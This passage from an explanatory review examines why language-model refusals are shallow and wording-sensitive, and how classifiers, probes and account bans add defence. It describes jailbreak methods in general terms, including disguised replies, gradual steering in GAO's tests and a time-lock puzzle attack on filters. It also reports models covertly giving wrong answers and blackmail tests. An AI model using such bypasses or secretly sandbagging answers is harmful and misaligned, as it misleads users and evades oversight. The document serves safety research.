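*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) tested how much of safety training consists of learning such openings. When the researchers gave models without safety training the first few words of a refusal and let them continue, the models produced far fewer harmful answers. The researchers also took harmful answers and compared how likely models with and without safety training were to write each token. The models differed greatly over the first few tokens and much less after that. Safety training seemed to have taught the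 models little beyond how to begin a refusal.

Front-loading can make a model more sensitive to wording. Suppose a model begins its reply to a harmful request with an apology 70% of the time, refuses whenever it does, and complies otherwise. If a new wording lowers the chance of an apology to 20%, the refusal rate drops by 50 points. If the model also stopped partway through half of its harmful answers, it would refuse 85% of the time with the original wording (70% + 0.5 × 30%) and 60% with the new one (20% + 0.5 × 80%), a drop of only 25 points.

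Qi and colleagues tried to train models to stop partway through a harmful reply, using examples that start out harmful and then turn into a refusal. The models became harder to attack in several ways. But a model can only stop if it recognizes the harm at some point, so the method should help less when the whole answer looks innocent.

These experiments used small, older Llama and Gemma models, and there are reasons to expect less front-loading in newer ones. A reasoning model works through a request before it starts its reply. OpenAI's safe-completion training also rewards replies that begin helpfully and leave out dangerous details later, which a model can't learn from opening phrases alone. An opening apology also doesn't always lead to a refusal. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* describes role-play tests in which models began to refuse and then drifted back to the harmful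 answer.

### Separate signals for harm and refusal

A model turns a prompt into long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers look in these for patterns, called directions, that become stronger or weaker with some property of the text or the model's behavior.

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Arditi, Obeso and colleagues found a direction for refusal in the activations of each of 13 open chat models. The models largely stopped refusing harmful requests when the researchers suppressed this direction, and refused harmless ones when they strengthened it. Suppressing it had little effect on most tests of the models' abilities. These results are much better evidence than any rewording could provide that refusal can be separated from a model's other abilities, because the researchers changed the refusal mechanism directly and then checked what else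 had changed.

Refusal now appears to involve more than one direction. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (Wollschläger et al., 2025) reports several directions that influence refusal independently. Refusal can still be detachable in that case, as long as changing those directions doesn't affect the model's knowledge.

A model also has to recognize that a request is harmful. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found that open models represent harmfulness separately from the decision to refuse. Strengthening the harmfulness signal made a model treat harmless requests as harmful, while strengthening the refusal signal made it refuse without changing its assessment of the request. A model can therefore comply with a request it represents as harmful or refuse one it represents as harmless.

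| | Strong refusal signal | Weak refusal signal |
|---|---|---|
| **Strong harm signal** | The model registers harm and refuses | The model registers harm and complies anyway |
| **Weak harm signal** | The model registers no harm and refuses anyway | The model registers no harm and complies |

Zhao and colleagues found that some attacks weaken the refusal signal but leave the harm signal mostly in place, so the model answers a request it has in effect classified as harmful. DeepSeek-R1's outward behavior in *VirtualCrime* looks similar. It nearly always rated the claim that the crimes were real as credible, but it never refused.

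This complicates the third step of the juror argument, that a refusal tracks the wording of a request rather than what it asks for. A model may accurately represent what the request asks for and still refuse or comply based on the wording. In that case, teaching it to recognize more kinds of harm wouldn't help much, because it already recognizes the harm in the request. To test this, researchers would have to measure both signals for the original and reworded requests.

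At Anthropic, Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025, *Circuits Updates*) observed harm and refusal signals working together in a commercial model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. They gave it 129 questions with two possible answers each, and it got all of them right. When they added a statement to each question suggesting that the user would do something harmful with the answer, it got 62 right (48.1%).

The researchers traced the drop to attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier parts of the text. Internal features that detect harm interacted with a single refusal feature, and together they kept the model from attending to the correct option. When the researchers turned down the refusal feature, accuracy recovered to 93%, so the model still had the information it needed to answer. Goel and colleagues present the result as preliminary, and it comes from a small 2024 model, but it fits both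 the separation that Zhao and colleagues found and the claim that refusal is detachable.

It also shows that counting refusals can miss cases where a model withholds an answer. The model picked the wrong letter instead of declining these questions, so a tester who searched for apologies would have found none. The tester also couldn't tell from the score alone whether the model was guessing, since a model that guessed every time and a model that deliberately answered half the questions wrongly would both score about 50%. A user who had mentioned a harmful purpose as a joke would have received a wrong answer with no sign that the model was withholding anything.

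Withholding knowledge seems to be easier than removing it. Some researchers try to make a model safer by "unlearning", further training meant to erase dangerous knowledge. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, examined open models after unlearning for cybersecurity and found that most of the methods appeared to hide the knowledge instead of erasing it. Unlearning isn't refusal, but when it only hides knowledge it has the same weakness, because someone who gets past whatever hides the knowledge can still use it.

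### Does wording affect ordinary answers too?

Models might change their refusals after a rewording simply because rewording changes their answers to all kinds of questions. *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (Navarro Carranza, 2025) tested this with two small open models on 599 ordinary multiple-choice questions from school science. Accuracy fell by 6 to 10 points when a different model paraphrased the questions but left the answer options unchanged. Some paraphrases added or dropped information, however, so changes in meaning may explain part of the drop.

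In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test with stronger models and better checks. They changed the wording or formatting of questions from six multiple-choice tests, and reviewers judged that 99.8% of the sampled changes kept all the crucial information. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy some of the models lost. Each number averages the losses from the most damaging change of its type on each of the six tests, so a typical change would lower accuracy less.

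| Model | Paraphrase | Typos, spacing and other word-level changes |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.38 | 6.49 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 5.66 | 9.32 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.49 | 7.54 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.00 | 9.42 |

Typos and odd spacing hurt all four models, but paraphrasing made almost no difference to three of them. The paraphrases may have had little effect because GPT-4o, which wrote them, tidied up the questions and made them easier. GPT-5 lost more, but might lose less with more reasoning.

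Romanou and colleagues also calculated how much of the variation in a model's results came from wording. They scored each answer 1 if it was right and 0 if it was wrong, then split the total variance into two parts:

total variance = variance between questions + average variance within a question.

The variance between questions is high if a model reliably gets some questions right and others wrong. The variance within a question is high if the model gets the same question right in one wording and wrong in another. Brittleness is the within-question variance divided by the total variance.

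The same calculation would work for refusals. In this invented example, three models each receive two requests in four wordings.

| Model | Request A refused | Request B refused | Refusal rate | Brittleness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 50% | 0% |
| Y | 3 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 50% | 75% |
| Z | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 50% | 100% |

All three have the same refusal rate, but X refuses one request and answers the other regardless of wording, while Z's refusals depend entirely on the wording. On the ordinary questions, brittleness was above 25% for the two commercial models and about half for most of the open ones. The researchers ran each wording only once, so these figures are partly due to chance. Brittleness is also a share of the variation, so a model that rarely makes mistakes can score high even if few of its answers change.

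Models are therefore sensitive to wording in general, but this sensitivity looks too small to explain the largest changes in refusals. The loss from paraphrasing was under 6 points even for GPT-5, while the rewrites in *Intent Laundering* raised attack success by roughly 70 to 85 points. That comparison is somewhat unfair, since Golchin and Wetter deliberately removed cues and also changed the setting. The synonym experiment by Zhang and colleagues gives a better one. Replacing an unimportant word changed the refusal rate by at most 2 points, similar to the effect of a paraphrase on most models' ordinary answers. The larger changes came from replacing a cue.

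Refusals are sensitive to words that suggest harm, but they don't seem unusually sensitive to wording in general. Harmful-sounding words make even ordinary answers unstable, as Claude 3.5 Haiku's drop from 100% to 48.1% shows. Some of this sensitivity is unavoidable. The answer to a science question doesn't depend on who is asking, but a model deciding whether to refuse often has to guess why the user is asking, and the user's words may be its only evidence.

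### Reasoning about rules and scoring the reply

If refusals depend on shortcuts that models learned from examples, one remedy is to teach models the rules behind the examples. *Deliberative Alignment* (Guan, Joglekar and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI trained its reasoning models to recall written safety policies and apply them before replying. OpenAI reported that both successful jailbreaks and over-refusals fell, whereas moving a cutoff lowers one but raises the other. The improvement extended to kinds of prompts left out of training, so the method may narrow the gap in coverage that Wei and colleagues described.

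But OpenAI trained o3 this way too, and its answers still depended heavily on the intent a prompt implied. Reasoning can help a model apply a rule more consistently, but if the rule depends on what the user seems to intend, even a consistent model will change its answer when the wording changes the apparent intent.

Reasoning did little to reduce sensitivity to wording on ordinary questions. Romanou and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.5 answered more questions correctly when it wrote out its reasoning, but typos, missing words and extra spaces still lowered its score by 2.38 points, compared with 2.79 without reasoning.

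It may also be getting harder to check whether a model decides by applying the rules. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's. A model could cite the right policy in its written reasoning and still be reacting to a cue.

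Safe-completion training instead scores the content of the reply, which amounts to training on the effects standard. If two wordings of a request lead to the same dangerous reply, the model gets no reward for either, however innocent one of the prompts looked. In principle, this rewards the model much more for keeping dangerous details out of its reply than for looking for signs of harm in the prompt.

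Both the model and the models that score its replies still have to recognize which details are dangerous. If a fictional setting or an invented stand-in hides the danger from both, training will reward the harmful reply. The results in *CyberDualEval* don't settle how well the method works on current systems, because few of the commercial systems' refusals came from the models themselves.

### Teaching reasons

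Anthropic has tried giving its models reasons for good behavior as well as examples of it. Kutasov and colleagues trained versions of Claude Sonnet 4 on different sets of examples, then measured how often each version misbehaved in three invented scenarios involving blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime.

| Extra training | Amount of text (tokens) | Misbehavior in the tests |
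|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Resisting similar temptations | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with the model explaining its values | about 30 million | about 3% |
| More examples with explanations | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advising a person who faces an ethical dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

Training on examples of the right behavior helped only a little, even though the examples closely resembled the tests. Adding explanations helped much more. Examples in which the model advised a person facing a dilemma matched the best result with about 1/28 as much text, even though the model didn't face the dilemma itself.

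Both the topic and the quality of the explanations mattered. Claude rewrote each reply in the advice examples to fit Anthropic's constitution, a document that sets out how Claude should behave and why. Without that step, the trained model misbehaved 19% of the time, hardly better than with no extra training.

A low score on the test could also be misleading. Training on situations like those in the test didn't reduce misbehavior in separate audits. The advice examples produced the best overall result on an older version of Anthropic's audit. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had been trained on test-like situations and almost never resorted to blackmail, but it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations unlike its training.

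When developers train a model against known rewordings, it may learn to refuse only those wordings, and the developers can no longer use them to detect the problem. Kutasov and colleagues still think it is sensible to train directly against a specific jailbreak. That seems right if the weakness is confined to one kind of prompt, but a model that generally relies on cues in the wording will have the same weakness with wordings nobody has tried.

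These tests all measured what a model does when it has an opportunity to misbehave, not how it responds when a user rewords a refused request. Those are different failures, though poor generalization may contribute to both. The researchers also worked mainly with Anthropic's small and medium-sized models and don't fully understand why some of the methods work.

### Does the improvement last and spread?

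Another approach is to shape what a model expects of AI systems by training it on documents about how an AI should act before the usual safety training. In *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026), two models went through identical safety training but ended up with different values because they had first been trained on documents about different sets of rules. Documents that explain the purpose of refusals might therefore steer a model away from the shortcut of refusing based on wording.

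Results from the two leading companies conflict. Kutasov and colleagues reduced blackmail from 65% to 19% by training a model on documents about Claude's constitution and stories about well-behaved AI. In related experiments, the benefits of the constitution documents lasted through later training that rewarded harmless behavior. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports that documents about badly behaved AI made a model behave worse in situations close to those in the documents, but this effect tended to disappear after the model learned to reason. On more realistic tests of conversations and tasks, scores were similar whether the documents described well-behaved or badly behaved AI.

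The experiments differ enough that both results could be right. Anthropic's documents explained one detailed set of principles, while OpenAI used documents from earlier research by another group. Anthropic's later training also rewarded harmless behavior, which may have reinforced what the model learned from the documents. OpenAI calls its results early and thinks other versions might work better. For now, there is little reason to assume that documents alone will make refusals more robust.

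*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) provides more direct evidence on jailbreaks. In the study, AI agents devised training methods for ten problems, including compliance with jailbreaks. The best methods significantly reduced the problems, and the improvement carried over to a test the agents hadn't trained against, to audits with longer conversations, and to models up to 4.7 times as large.

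This is encouraging, because a fix for a few specific wordings probably wouldn't carry over so widely. But the public jailbreak tests include HarmBench, which Golchin and Wetter criticize for its many triggering cues. A model can improve on such a test by reacting more strongly to cues, and the same shortcut would work on a second test with similar vocabulary. A more convincing test would include harmful requests without the usual cues and harmless requests with them.

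Lindsey was less optimistic in a December 2026 post for Anthropic's interpretability team, writing that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. The post sets out research priorities and does not report an experiment, so it is weaker evidence than a measured result. But Anthropic published it seven months after its own *Teaching Claude Why*, and the company has strong reasons to want its training to work.

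The two assessments are compatible. Kutasov and colleagues showed that some training generalizes much better than other training, but not that the problem is solved. Their own direct training generalized poorly, as Lindsey describes. Neither assessment tests whether a model that has learned the reasons for a rule will apply it to the same request in wordings it has never seen, which is the important question for refusals.

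## Classifiers and account checks around the model

Even if a model's refusals depend on how a request is worded, a company can put other checks around the model, and these can block requests that the model itself would answer. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) measured how much each part of such a system contributed at Anthropic. They compared four setups on a random sample of prompts that testers had written to extract information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

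| Setup | Attack success |
|---|---|
| Model without safety training | about 16% |
| Model with safety training | about 14% |
| The same, with a classifier on prompts | 2% |
| The same, with classifiers on prompts and replies | 0.5% |

Safety training stopped only about one in eight attacks that would otherwise have worked. The classifiers stopped nearly all the rest, so a system can be far more robust than its model alone.

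The 16% looks low for a model with no safety training. Sharma and colleagues think the testers had changed their questions so much to get past the guardrails that the answers no longer gave them what they wanted. A rewording can fail without being refused if it no longer asks for the same thing.

### What a classifier can read

A classifier on prompts has the same weakness as the model, since it reads words that the user chose. A classifier on replies has an advantage because a usable recipe has to name materials and steps, even if the attacker has removed every alarming word from the prompt. Anthropic's reply classifier scores the text as the model writes it and cuts the reply off once the score passes a threshold.

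To get past a classifier that checks replies, an attacker has to disguise the reply as well as the prompt. Suppose a researcher tells the model to answer the juror question with "sunny" for guilty and "rainy" for not guilty, and the model replies "Sunny". A classifier that reads only the reply would classify it as a remark about the weather, but one that also reads the prompt can identify it as a verdict.

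*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that attackers got past Anthropic's earlier classifiers by using similar disguises and by scattering a request among harmless material. The company's newer classifiers therefore evaluate each reply alongside the conversation that led to it.

Disguising a request can also make the model's answers worse. Claude Opus 4 normally scored 74.2% on a test of difficult science questions, but 32.3% under one attack and 49% under another. This gap worried the researchers because it suggests that someone could find a disguise that lowers accuracy less.

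Reading the whole conversation can also reveal a request that the user has split into harmless-looking steps, or a stated purpose that conflicts with something the user said earlier. The parents in *Raine v. OpenAI* allege that their son's earlier messages contradicted the fictional purpose he gave. But a monitor that reads one conversation at a time misses a user who gets a refusal and starts a new conversation, so the company has to look at the account to connect the two.

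### When every layer believes the same story

Adding checks helps most when they make different mistakes. Suppose a company has three checks, and each misses 10% of harmful requests. If their mistakes are independent, 0.1% of harmful requests get past all three (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). If they all miss the same requests, 10% still get through, and the second and third checks add nothing.

A system that relies on the user's stated purpose is more likely to produce the second result. A thief who says he owns a shop gives the same story to the prompt classifier, the model and the conversation monitor. If the story gets him past one of them, it will probably get him past the others.

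A claimed purpose can probably affect the safeguards outside a model too. *CyberDualEval* provides some evidence of this: stating a purpose made GPT-5.6 Terra easier to misuse, even though nearly all the commercial systems' refusals came from outside the models.

A more useful layer would draw on information that the user's story can't change. A reply classifier can judge what the reply would let a reader do, whoever asked for it. An account check can use the person's recent activity, or whether an employer has vouched for them.

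### Anthropic's 2025 classifiers

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are named after a constitution, a list of rules about what to block and what to allow. (It is separate from the constitution that describes Claude's character.) For chemical weapons, the blocked categories include purifying restricted chemicals, and the allowed ones include explaining high-school chemistry. A language model wrote example prompts and replies for each category. The researchers then translated and paraphrased the examples and combined them with known jailbreaks.

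This training addresses two of the reasons why refusals depend on wording. The classifier trains on many versions of the same request, which narrows the gap in coverage, and on harmless examples about the same subject, which make alarming vocabulary a less reliable sign of a harmful request. Sharma and colleagues found that the list of allowed categories was essential for limiting over-refusal.

They were mainly concerned with universal jailbreaks, single strategies that work on the great majority of questions in a field. They reasoned that a novice in weapons science would need correct, detailed help with many steps and couldn't tell a good answer from a bad one. As a rough illustration, a novice with an independent 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each of ten steps would get all ten about 0.6% of the time. The steps aren't independent, though, because a strategy that works on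 one question often works on the next, and a universal jailbreak is the extreme case of this.

Anthropic invited 405 people to look for a single strategy that would make a prototype answer ten questions about weapons, and offered up to $15,000 for success. About 183 took an active part, spending between 3,242 and 7,417 hours by the researchers' estimate. No one found a strategy that produced answers to all ten questions with even half the detail an unrestricted model would give. Nine of the 113 reports reached that level on more than six questions.

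Rewording was one of the two main approaches in the most successful reports. The testers either rephrased a harmful question as an innocent one or got the model to write so much that some of the text was bound to earn points. Sharma and colleagues argue that both approaches mostly exploited the scoring, and the results under a stricter standard support them. No report succeeded on more than five questions when an answer had to match the detail of an unrestricted model's, though five detailed answers are still a partial failure.

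The prototype also blocked about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude's website, which would make it useless as a product. Anthropic then built a more practical version, covering only chemical weapons, and ran automated tests on jailbreaks that were not in its training data. Attacks succeeded 86% of the time with safety training alone and less than 5% of the time with the classifiers added. The 86% is much higher than the 14% in the earlier comparison partly because the researchers had removed prompts that failed even on an unrestricted model. The classifiers raised refusals on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the computing required by 23.7%.

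The two results describe different systems. People spent thousands of hours attacking a system that was too strict to sell, while the usable system was tested only with automated attacks.

A software error caused what at first looked like a universal jailbreak in one report. The classifier had detected the harmful text, but the error let users see up to 128 more tokens afterward. A good classifier can't make up for a fault in the code that acts on its decisions, so a company has to test the whole product.

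### The 2026 successor

Reading prompts and replies together made the classifiers use about 50% more computing, so Cunningham and colleagues looked for ways to reduce it. Their final system starts with a probe, a simple formula applied to the model's own activations as it writes. The probe needs little computing because the model has already produced the activations. In the researchers' example, it takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier. The probe checks all traffic and passes the most suspicious 5.5% to a separate classifier, and the system then combines their scores.

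Combining the probe with the separate classifier was also more accurate than using either alone. They disagreed more often than two separate classifiers did, so one could catch some of what the other missed.

The table shows the results of paid testers' attacks on four designs. A high-risk weakness is an attack that got answers to more than five of eight weapons questions, with at least half the detail of an unrestricted model's answers. The cost column compares each design's extra computing with that of the oldest design.

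| Design | Attempts | High-risk weaknesses | Relative cost | Traffic blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompts and replies | 695,000 | 13 | 100% | 0.073% |
| One classifier reading both together | 226,000 | 2 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Cheap classifier first, then a stronger one | 569,000 | 5 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Probe first, then a classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The final design is much cheaper to run and blocks only about one message in 2,000. It is probably no easier to beat than the earlier designs, but the evidence that it is the hardest to beat is weaker. At the oldest design's rate, 198,000 attempts would find between three and four weaknesses on average, but would still find one or none about 12% of the time by chance. The testers' questions and payments also changed between some of the trials.

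Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final design. The one high-risk attack took 30 hours to find and failed on at least one of the eight questions. This is strong evidence that not every determined user can get past these classifiers by changing a few words.

These safeguards can still be beaten. In a footnote, Cunningham and colleagues say that experts outside the paid program found universal jailbreaks for the third design in the table, using automated tools and considerable effort. Government testers had also found a universal jailbreak against an earlier version of Anthropic's safeguards. According to CyberScoop's *Top AI companies have spent months working with US, UK governments*, it was so serious that Anthropic restructured the safeguards instead of patching them.

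Low average refusal rates can also hide frequent refusals for particular users, since most people never ask about dangerous chemicals or viruses. In 2025, refusals rose more noticeably on harmless chemistry questions than on ordinary traffic. In the newer study, the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did. Digi.no's *KI-chatboter blir lurt til å gi oppskrifter på biologiske våpen* (2026) reports that Claude refused questions containing the word "pathogen" from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which was trying to trace a virus outbreak on a cruise ship. The article doesn't establish whether a classifier or the model refused. If the refusals depended on that word, they relied on the kind of shortcut that training on harmless examples is meant to prevent.

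### How much harder expert attacks have become

Outside testing is especially valuable here because Anthropic designed, tested and sells the systems in the table. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, began attacking OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse in May 2025. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes several months in which the institute found weaknesses, OpenAI fixed them, and the institute tried again. The institute sent more than a dozen detailed reports, some of which led to better-trained classifiers and others to fixes for settings that let harmful text in or out unchecked.

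The testers had far more help than a real attacker would. They could see unreleased versions of the safeguards, use models with some guardrails removed, and read the reasoning of OpenAI's monitoring models. OpenAI also switched off account bans for them.

OpenAI writes that, by the end, a universal attack on the full system required sophisticated techniques and set off many warnings while the testers were developing it. A real attacker would probably have lost their account before finishing. The institute thought the safeguards had become substantially stronger.

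That suggests the attacks became harder for experts, but OpenAI doesn't say how many hours they took at the start or the end, so the size of the change is unclear. Anthropic's reported times don't show a steady trend. Four attacks on its oldest design worked on all eight questions, and the people who found them reported spending 27 hours on average. The only such attack on the next design took 100 hours. For the third design, the average time to find a high-risk weakness was 33 hours, though these weaknesses were less complete. With so few successes, one unusually quick or slow tester can change the average a lot.

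Banning an account after repeated warnings protects a model in a different way from blocking individual messages with a classifier. If an attacker needs 1,000 tries to perfect an attack, a system that only blocks messages, and catches 99% of them, will let about ten through. A system that also bans the account after 20 blocked messages will usually end the attempt long before the thousandth try. The attacker can open another account, but must then pass whatever checks the company makes on new users. Bans work best against the person who develops an attack, because someone who gets a finished one from somebody else may set off few warnings.

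### Who is asking

Suspensions often come too late to prevent the answer. Hundreds of people asked ChatGPT about making poisons or biological weapons, the *Wall Street Journal* reported in July 2026. Some received step-by-step guides that OpenAI employees thought a high-school biology student could follow, according to The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes*. OpenAI suspended the accounts but didn't report the users to the authorities, which US law didn't require it to do.

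OpenAI told the newspaper that most of the requests concerned poisons, according to Pearl (2026) in *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons*. The case is still a reason to be cautious about the results from paid testing, because a safeguard can hold up well against a fixed set of eight questions and fail on others that real users ask.

Account checks can also use facts that never appear in the conversation. In September 2026, Anthropic said it had blocked accounts whose work with Claude could have supported biological weapons. McPhillips (2026) reports in *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* that users in the company's five case studies had evaded regional access controls and disguised the purpose of their research. Rewording a request does not change the account's location, and an attempt to hide that location is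 itself a reason for suspicion.

The people in the case studies were working scientists, and Anthropic couldn't be certain whether they intended harm. An identity check would have confirmed that they were scientists but wouldn't have revealed what they planned to do with the results. Over 30 days, Anthropic found about 35 research efforts with potentially worrying activity, some of which may have been entirely legitimate.

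The strictest approach is to let only selected organizations use a model. Cisco's *Shields up* says that leading developers began restricting their most advanced models in early 2026 because of security risks. Cisco worked with Anthropic on its Mythos Preview model and got access to OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber. Outsiders can't get around a model's refusals by rewording requests if they have no access to it. But this approach also excludes honest people whose employers weren't selected, including many of the defenders who would benefit most.

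OpenAI's account checks on its public models loosen or tighten limits instead of shutting people out. Two people who send the same words can therefore get different answers, which isn't possible with a classifier that reads only those words. The checks still depend on the company correctly judging who is behind the account.

### Which subjects have this protection

The strongest results all concern a few subjects. Anthropic's final 2026 design covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and the UK institute's work with OpenAI concerned biology. OpenAI's topic classifiers also cover cybersecurity. Anthropic treats biology as especially dangerous because a virus could spread far beyond its first target, and because cheaper DNA synthesis and standard laboratory kits have removed some of the practical obstacles that used to protect the public.

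The model's own refusals may be the main guardrail for a request to play a juror, and for many harmful requests about fraud or harassment. Evidence that those refusals are brittle therefore still matters for most of what people ask, even if it has little bearing on requests about weapons.

Concentrating the defenses this way makes sense. A classifier for nerve agents has a fairly narrow target, and few people have a good reason to ask for a detailed production method. A classifier for scam letters would have to distinguish them from millions of ordinary sales emails and short stories, and a stricter cutoff would reduce bypasses but increase over-refusals.

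### Cisco's questions about biological weapons

Cisco's test from July 2026 seems to contradict Anthropic's results. *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Cisco's researchers got information about biological weapons from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five messages by gradually steering the conversation.

The article's headline also gives attack success rates of up to 88%. That figure is for Grok 4.1 Fast without reasoning in Cisco's general test in May, which covered subjects from profanity to murder. Grok wasn't one of the three chatbots in the biology test. The five Claude models in the May test failed in 11 to 16% of attacks over several messages. Neither figure is a success rate for questions about biological weapons.

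The July result counts against classifiers only if some were running, and the published account doesn't include that information or the model versions. If Cisco left out the products' content filters, as Conley and Chang did in May, the result is further evidence that the models' own refusals are brittle, as Anthropic's comparison of the four setups suggested.

If the researchers used the ordinary apps with every safeguard on, the result is more serious, but how serious depends on what the chatbots told them. "Information about biological weapons" could mean the history of a Soviet program or a usable production method. Anthropic's testers had to get at least half the detail of an unrestricted model's answer. They also tried gradual steering in 2025, so the classifiers had already been tested against Cisco's general approach. To settle the matter, Cisco would need to name the versions, confirm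 which safeguards were active and have experts compare the answers with those of an unrestricted model.

### A theoretical limit on filters

Even a filter that passes every test might fail against an attack that nobody has tried. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) used cryptography to prove that no filter of a certain kind can stop every attack.

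Their main proof relies on time-lock puzzles, which let anyone lock a message quickly but let no one open it without a long series of calculations. Each calculation needs the result of the one before, so extra computers don't help. Cryptographers have good candidates for such puzzles but haven't proved them secure, so the theorem assumes that secure ones exist.

The filter in the theorem reads prompts and must run much faster than the model it protects. This is reasonable in practice, because a filter that could do everything the model does would need as much computing power, and the company might as well use it in place of the model. The filter's designers can send the model test prompts and study the replies, but the finished filter doesn't have full access to the model's internal workings. It must also let nearly all harmless prompts through, since otherwise it could succeed by blocking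 everything.

Suppose a puzzle takes ten seconds to solve, and the model has twenty seconds but the filter has only one. An attacker locks a harmful instruction in the puzzle and hides the puzzle in the word choices of an ordinary-looking prompt. The model has time to solve the puzzle and follow the instruction, but the filter can't solve it in time, so it can't tell the prompt from an innocent one. Ball and colleagues prove that for any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, there is a model and a matching source of harmful prompts for which every such filter fails.

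The proof shows only that such a model exists, by constructing one that opens puzzles and obeys the instructions inside. It doesn't show that Claude or ChatGPT behaves this way, or how often real attacks would succeed. Ball and colleagues accept that their model may seem contrived, but reply that contrived weaknesses in cryptography have often turned into real ones. Their example is a flaw in programs on the Ethereum network that thieves used in 2016 to steal more than $60 million.

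They also prove that a filter that reads both the prompt and the reply can fail when the harm in the reply is hard to recognize, even if the filter has more computing time than the model. Their example is a long business plan that subtly recommends excluding certain customers. They note that an output filter is trivial to build if harm is easy to recognize. Weapon recipes in plain language are closer to the easy case, which may be one reason classifiers do well on them.

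Ball and colleagues conclude that filters outside a model can't make it safe. Their proofs support this as a claim about guarantees, but they don't show that outside filters are useless. The theorem about prompts also doesn't rule out filters that are as powerful as the model, or filters that can read its internal activity. Anthropic's 2026 system already reads some of this activity, using a probe on the activations that the model produces while working on a request. In the puzzle example, a probe could look for signs of harm after the model had solved the puzzle, although the theory doesn't guarantee that a simple probe would find them.

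The theorem does not cover account checks, where a company may know that the sender has already set off 20 warnings. It only compares a harmful prompt with an innocent one that no fast filter can tell apart.

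## Whom refusals slow: novices and determined actors

Harrington and Stillwell conclude that refusals slow novices but do little to stop determined actors. The same person can be both. A novice may lack skill in prompting AI or in the harmful activity, and a determined actor is anyone who keeps trying after a refusal. A chemist who has never used a chatbot is a novice only at prompting, while a teenager who uses chatbots every day but has never been in a laboratory is a novice only at chemistry. Either of them might give up after one refusal or keep trying for a week.

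People who are bad at prompting need more tries to get past a refusal, and people who give up easily try fewer times. Skill in the activity they're asking about matters later, because a person who gets an answer still has to be able to use it. An expert may already know the answer and not need to ask.

### GAO's covert tests

In spring 2026, investigators from GAO, the US Congress's watchdog agency, secretly tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. They randomly assigned two to plan a bombing with many casualties and the other two to plan an attack on the electrical grid. Every test triggered a refusal, the removal of information or an account suspension. The investigators got past these safeguards with what GAO calls common techniques, and in less than 12 hours each chatbot had produced a plan that GAO judged feasible. GAO withheld the prompts and didn't reveal which chatbot produced which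 plan.

*AI Safety Can Be Lied To* (Brinsa, 2026), an article for the consultancy Seikouri, reports that the investigators used ordinary subscriber accounts and posed as people with limited knowledge of AI. They first tried prewritten prompts from a US standards agency, a nonprofit research organization and academic papers, which failed on all four chatbots. The investigators then improvised, basing each message on the chatbot's last answer, and this worked. They had allowed 24 working hours per test to get a feasible plan, but every test took less than half that time.

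GAO's investigators used false identities, which limited what a chatbot could learn about them, but they weren't novices. They had collected published attack prompts, they knew some common techniques, and it was their job to continue after a refusal. GAO's result is therefore good evidence about determined actors, but weaker evidence about people who don't know how to prompt an AI system. GAO notes that the time needed could vary with the topic and the user's experience.

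The failure of the prewritten prompts is somewhat reassuring, because one worry about jailbreaks is that an expert will find one and thousands of novices will copy it. The prompts may have failed because the companies had already trained their systems against published ones. The investigators succeeded instead by carrying on a conversation, which requires patience and some ingenuity but not much technical knowledge.

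### How GAO checked the plans

According to Brinsa, the investigators consulted a bomb squad commander and an official at an association of electric companies. They also visited suggested locations and checked whether buying the suggested materials would alert anyone. They didn't build or attack anything, and they couldn't verify every step because of safety and time constraints. GAO called a plan viable if someone could probably act on it using what the chatbot had supplied. A viable plan could still fail, because success also depends on things outside the plan, such as the police.

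The plans contained mistakes. Mascaro (2026), in *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks*, reports that investigators who visited the sites found roads in the wrong place and walls that would have blocked the view. Brinsa writes that another plan relied on a public event that wasn't taking place. A careful attacker would probably notice and correct such errors on a visit, but someone who trusted the chatbot might not. Even after a successful bypass, the outcome therefore depends partly on the person's own skill.

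The tests also can't be used to rank the chatbots. ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026) reports that the investigators tested each chatbot only once, on only one of the two tasks.

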